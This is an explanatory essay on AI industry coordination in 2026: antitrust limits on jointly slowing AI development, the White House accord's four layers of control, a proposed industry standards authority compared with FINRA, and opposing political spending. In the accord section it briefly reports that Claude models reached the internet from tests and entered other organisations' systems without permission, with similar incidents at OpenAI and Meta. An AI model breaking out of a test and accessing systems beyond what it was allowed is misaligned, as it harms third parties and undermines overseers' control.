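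The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Competitors may reach the same conclusion independently and say so in public. Google's four models in seven weeks should help the defence, because a group that had agreed to slow down would be unlikely to behave this way. Anthropic can argue that it decided on its delay alone, and nobody else has matched it.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reported on 3 October that the court had not yet certified the suit as a class action, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers. There seems to have been no important ruling since.

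The legal risk depends on what the companies coordinate:

| Conduct | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Very low | It has made no agreement with a competitor |
| Several companies ask the government to regulate | Low | US law generally protects such requests |
| Companies share safety research, jailbreaks or warnings about attacks | Fairly low | Customers benefit, and the companies can still compete on products |
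| Companies adopt common safety standards | Moderate | Standards can shut out smaller rivals or become a limit on output |
| Companies agree on training limits, release dates or the rate of progress | High | They directly restrict how they compete |

Amodei's second step and Pachocki's common limits both include conduct from the last row, so trying to escape Hobbes's war by agreement carries legal risk. A company that slows down alone takes the least legal risk but is most exposed to its rivals. If it first gets them to promise to slow down too, it is less exposed to them but much more likely to lose in court.

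Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. Several thought existing law could already distinguish honest safety work from a cartel. Companies unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition.

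Another expert raised a more serious problem with a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, under the law, competitors can't decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. This expert wanted guidance, but opposed asking officials or judges to weigh safety against lost competition.

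Altman's view is therefore mostly right about information sharing and joint research, and Amodei's about limits on speed. Miller, who advises companies on antitrust law, also finds more room for joint safety work in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than one might expect from the argument over a waiver. Congress has considered a limited exemption in a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, which would protect AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill would reduce the legal risk of the Frontier Model Forum's work, but would not cover an agreement to train models more slowly.

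### Who should set the pace

Some critics object to companies deciding how fast to develop AI at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei proposed slowing down. The company had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A leader benefits if everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it.

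The objection is strong against the second step of Amodei's plan, in which the companies would help set the limits. It is weaker against what Anthropic has done, because a company that wanted to protect its lead would not delay its own model while its rivals carried on. Amodei has also asked for outside evaluators and a law that would bind his own company.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that in Amodei's "race to the top", Anthropic is still racing. He argues that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly concedes both points, writing that being ahead accelerates the field and that setting an example also works from behind, though less powerfully.

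Others think the pledges are too weak to matter. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. If there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, as he optimistically assumes, the waits add up to 84 days at most.

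Trump adviser David Sacks has objected that companies worried about the pace can act without new rules. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do so. But it also supports the employees' reply that competition discourages companies from acting alone, because Anthropic is the only company known to have postponed a frontier model for a reason other than an accident in the two months after September's endorsements.

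## The White House accord and the planned standards authority

Anthropic delayed its model alone, but two months earlier it had made a joint promise with most of its American rivals. On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI and also develops models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

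### Four layers of control

The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the text, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

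1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
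4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking followed a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

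This structure resembles the one that American law has required for company accounts since the Enron scandal. A listed company must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But the law also punishes executives who knowingly certify false accounts, and a public board inspects the auditors. The accord has neither. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose a client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had the same conflict of interest.

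Under the accord, the auditor also has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough. Suppose a company designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with chemical weapons. If the auditor finds that it stops 60%, the company passes. A rival whose filter stops 95% but was meant to stop 99% would fail, although its model is much safer. Auditors could avoid this result only if the companies first agreed on how good a filter should be.

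The four layers also don't require a company to delay a model or publish what its auditor finds. The reports go to the company's own board, so if OpenAI's auditor found a serious weakness, OpenAI's directors would learn of it, but Anthropic and Google would have no right to know. The accord may therefore make each company more careful without reassuring its rivals.

### What "voluntary" means

The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories committed to the measures while accepting that it might eventually make sense to turn them into law.

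In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said that the companies wanted to give customers and the American public confidence in the technology, and that the accord was not "the only thing that we will ever do". He also called it an accord that the whole industry could accept. It probably requires so little because it had to be acceptable both to Amodei, who thinks the industry should slow down, and to Huang and Zuckerberg, who are much less worried.

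A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safeguards. These risks give a company a reason to promise only what it is sure to do. But they depend on somebody discovering the broken promise, which is difficult when the audits are private.

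The government also has informal power over the signatories. In 2026 it had already blacklisted Anthropic over a contract dispute and effectively forced two of the company's models off the market for several weeks. A company might keep a morally binding promise to Trump because it fears similar treatment. But such a threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can overlook a violation by a company they like or punish a careful company for something unrelated to safety.

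### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The accord set no timetable, but a White House task force on AI later did. The task force met representatives of all six companies and set a deadline for them to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

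These dates make the accord more than symbolic, but the order of the steps is awkward because the companies are to hire auditors before the standards for the controls are due. Auditors can begin by learning how a company works, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic, but they cannot give comparable verdicts on all six companies until the standards exist.

In December it was too early to tell, by the accord's own measure, whether anyone had complied. The companies had given up little so far. Auditors cost money and may find embarrassing faults, but a rival that skipped the audit would save a few months of fees and staff time and would not gain a technical lead. A company would give up more if its board committee held back a model because of what an auditor found.

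Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were also among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles on "human-centred" AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the industry to a meeting in Scotland. Negotiations took about two months, less time than it is taking to set up a body with the power to judge the companies.

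### From federal oversight to an industry body

The federal government had tried a voluntary system of its own that summer. An executive order of 2 June called for a federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but ruled out using it to require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but it did not publish the text.

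In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Some tests must remain confidential, since publishing a list of questions about nerve agents would help people who want to make them and let developers train their models on the questions. But the government could have published who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens when a model fails. A group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework in a September letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

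In July, Hassabis had proposed a different arrangement, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Altman and Amodei also published plans, and all three plans appeared within five weeks. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that all three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have.

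OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is the best-established fact about the project because a company involved stated it openly.

The details are less certain because they come from a report in The Information that relied on unnamed sources and that other outlets repeated. Stan wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned a body of their own. The public-private version had reportedly stalled. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026) said the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The founders hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early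 in 2027, and it would operate without direct government supervision.

The authority does not seem to have opened by early December, and the companies have published no charter, budget or list of directors. Its rules could still be stricter than the reports suggest. The accord may also have changed the plan, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is much of what the three founders wanted the authority to do. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI are now included in the accord's talks but, as far as is known, not in the talks about the authority.

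### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members. Federal law normally requires a firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only one. It writes rules, inspects firms and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and a broker who refuses to answer its questions can lose the right to work in the securities business.

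The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses before the SEC can appeal to a federal court. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could put a company out of business on its own authority.

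Without a new law, an authority for AI would differ from FINRA in nearly every power that matters:

| Power | FINRA | An AI authority without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary; a developer can refuse to join or leave |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC has approved them | Binding only on developers that accept them |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony | Only the access that members grant by contract |
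| Fines | Can impose them on any member | Only if members agree to them in advance |
| Expulsion | Ends most of a firm's business with the public | Damages a developer's reputation, but it can go on selling |
| Oversight | The SEC, then the courts | No direct government supervision, according to press reports |
| Antitrust | Considerable protection, because the SEC supervises it | Little or none |

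The most important difference between FINRA and SAFA is what a member loses when its membership ends. A broker that FINRA expels loses its livelihood. An AI developer that left SAFA would keep its models, chips and customers, and could stop paying for whatever the standards required. Some customers might avoid it, as they might avoid untested products in Askell and colleagues' model, but SAFA could not require them to.

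Fines would have to be very large to replace that threat. If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, and the authority catches it with probability *q*, then a fine *F* makes the violation unprofitable only when

*q* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* / *q*

If skipping a month of safety tests brought a developer $500 million in extra sales, and the authority had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the developer. If embedded evaluators caught nine violations in ten, a fine of about $556 million would be enough. By comparison, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in 2021, which was then the largest penalty in FINRA's history.

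The companies could create such a penalty by contract, which American courts would already be able to enforce. Each might deposit $1 billion with a bank and agree to forfeit it if an independent arbitrator found that it had broken the rules. But each company would then be risking that money on the arbitrator's judgement of whether its tests were good enough, and experts still disagree about how to test these models. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the founders plan this.

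SAFA's small membership creates another problem. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much harm to itself. SAFA would begin with three large founders. OpenAI and the inspectors would both know that if SAFA expelled OpenAI, it would lose one of the three and much of its claim to set standards for the industry.

### How a voluntary body can gain power

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also started as a voluntary body in 1939. But Congress had allowed its members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out made less money. Congress did not make membership in such an association compulsory for most brokers until 1983.

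Members of an AI authority could try something similar. Nvidia could sell its newest chips first to certified developers, or Google, Microsoft and Amazon could refuse to offer uncertified models through their cloud services. Either would make it harder for developers to stay outside the authority. But if the companies agreed on this among themselves, a court might treat it as an illegal boycott of their smaller competitors, because SAFA has no law like the one that permitted the securities dealers to discriminate.

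The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because a disaster at one plant could close every plant. The institute inspects plants and reports privately to their owners, but has no legal power to shut a plant down. Its inspections still affect what owners pay for insurance, and chief executives learn their plants' scores in front of their peers.

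One catastrophe could bring severe regulation on all AI developers too. But the nuclear institute has always worked beside a government regulator that can close a plant. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes, and the owner did not thoroughly reform it until the regulator shut it in 1987. Electricity companies also rarely competed for the same customers at the time, so a nuclear company that spent an extra month on maintenance did not fall behind a competitor.

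### Rules against newcomers

If the leading companies run a standards body, they may write rules that suit themselves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the government's unpublished framework, which officials had discussed with the large ones. Start-ups can't prepare for tests they haven't seen, and SAFA could repeat this problem if its three founders settle the standards before anyone else joins.

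Compliance costs favour large companies even when the rules are public. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company may welcome the expense if it keeps the smaller one out of the market.

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, because a standard that requires companies to monitor users or to be able to withdraw a model would exclude them however safe their models were. A fairer standard would judge models by what people could do with them, regardless of how they are distributed. It might require, for example, that a model give no useful help with biological weapons to an expert who is free to retrain it. Many open-weight models with dangerous abilities would still fail such a standard.

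Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, so it benefits when more companies train their own models. Huang signed the accord, but in January 2026 he had said on the podcast *No Priors* that AI executives who ask governments for more regulation have a conflict of interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation more sharply in November 2025. After Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that used Claude, he wrote that people were exaggerating such dangers so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta's commercial position has since become less clear, because it no longer promises to release the weights of all its best models. Neither company seems to have taken a detailed public position on SAFA.

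Supporters of common standards reply that the rules can exempt small companies. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that transparency rules apply only to developers that each year earn at least around $100 million in revenue or spend at least around $1 billion on research and equipment. California's law has a higher revenue threshold. Shared standards could even help a newcomer, because it would avoid the cost of developing its own tests and could show customers the same certificate as Google.

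Exempting companies by revenue also has a weakness, since a small company can copy a large one's model and publish something just as dangerous. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would handle this better, but someone has to measure those capabilities and set the threshold, and critics of the three founders do not trust them to do it. FINRA addresses a similar distrust by having more public than industry representatives on its board. SAFA could do the same without any new law, and whether it does will be better evidence of its founders' intentions than its mission statement.

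### Opposing money in the midterm elections

The companies and their executives disagreed much more openly about legislation. In the campaign for the November 2026 congressional and state elections, they financed opposing political groups. By February, their announced sums were already large:

| Group or company | Amount | Source of the money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | One light national framework instead of separate state laws |
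| Meta's political groups | $65 million planned | Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | Anthropic and other donors | Stronger safeguards, and no federal ban on state laws without them |

Brockman's donation to Leading the Future was personal, but seven months later he signed the accord on OpenAI's behalf. Amodei also signed, while his company, Anthropic, was funding the opposing group, Public First Action. Leading the Future alone had raised more than six times what Anthropic gave, although Public First Action hoped to raise at least $50 million in total.

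The two sides spent against each other in a New York congressional primary. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act's requirements are much the same as those in the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish voluntarily. By late February, Leading the Future had spent about $1.1 million against Bores, and a group linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him.

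Someone can consistently support a safety standard and oppose a law that requires it. Laws differ from state to state and are hard to amend when the technology changes, and Leading the Future's backers argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Yet a developer that expects its rivals to break a voluntary standard should want a law, because the law would bind the rivals too. Those who pay to prevent such a law either trust their rivals more than Anthropic does or want to remain free to break the standard themselves. The accord fits both explanations, because all six companies could sign it without agreeing on whether anyone should be able to enforce it.
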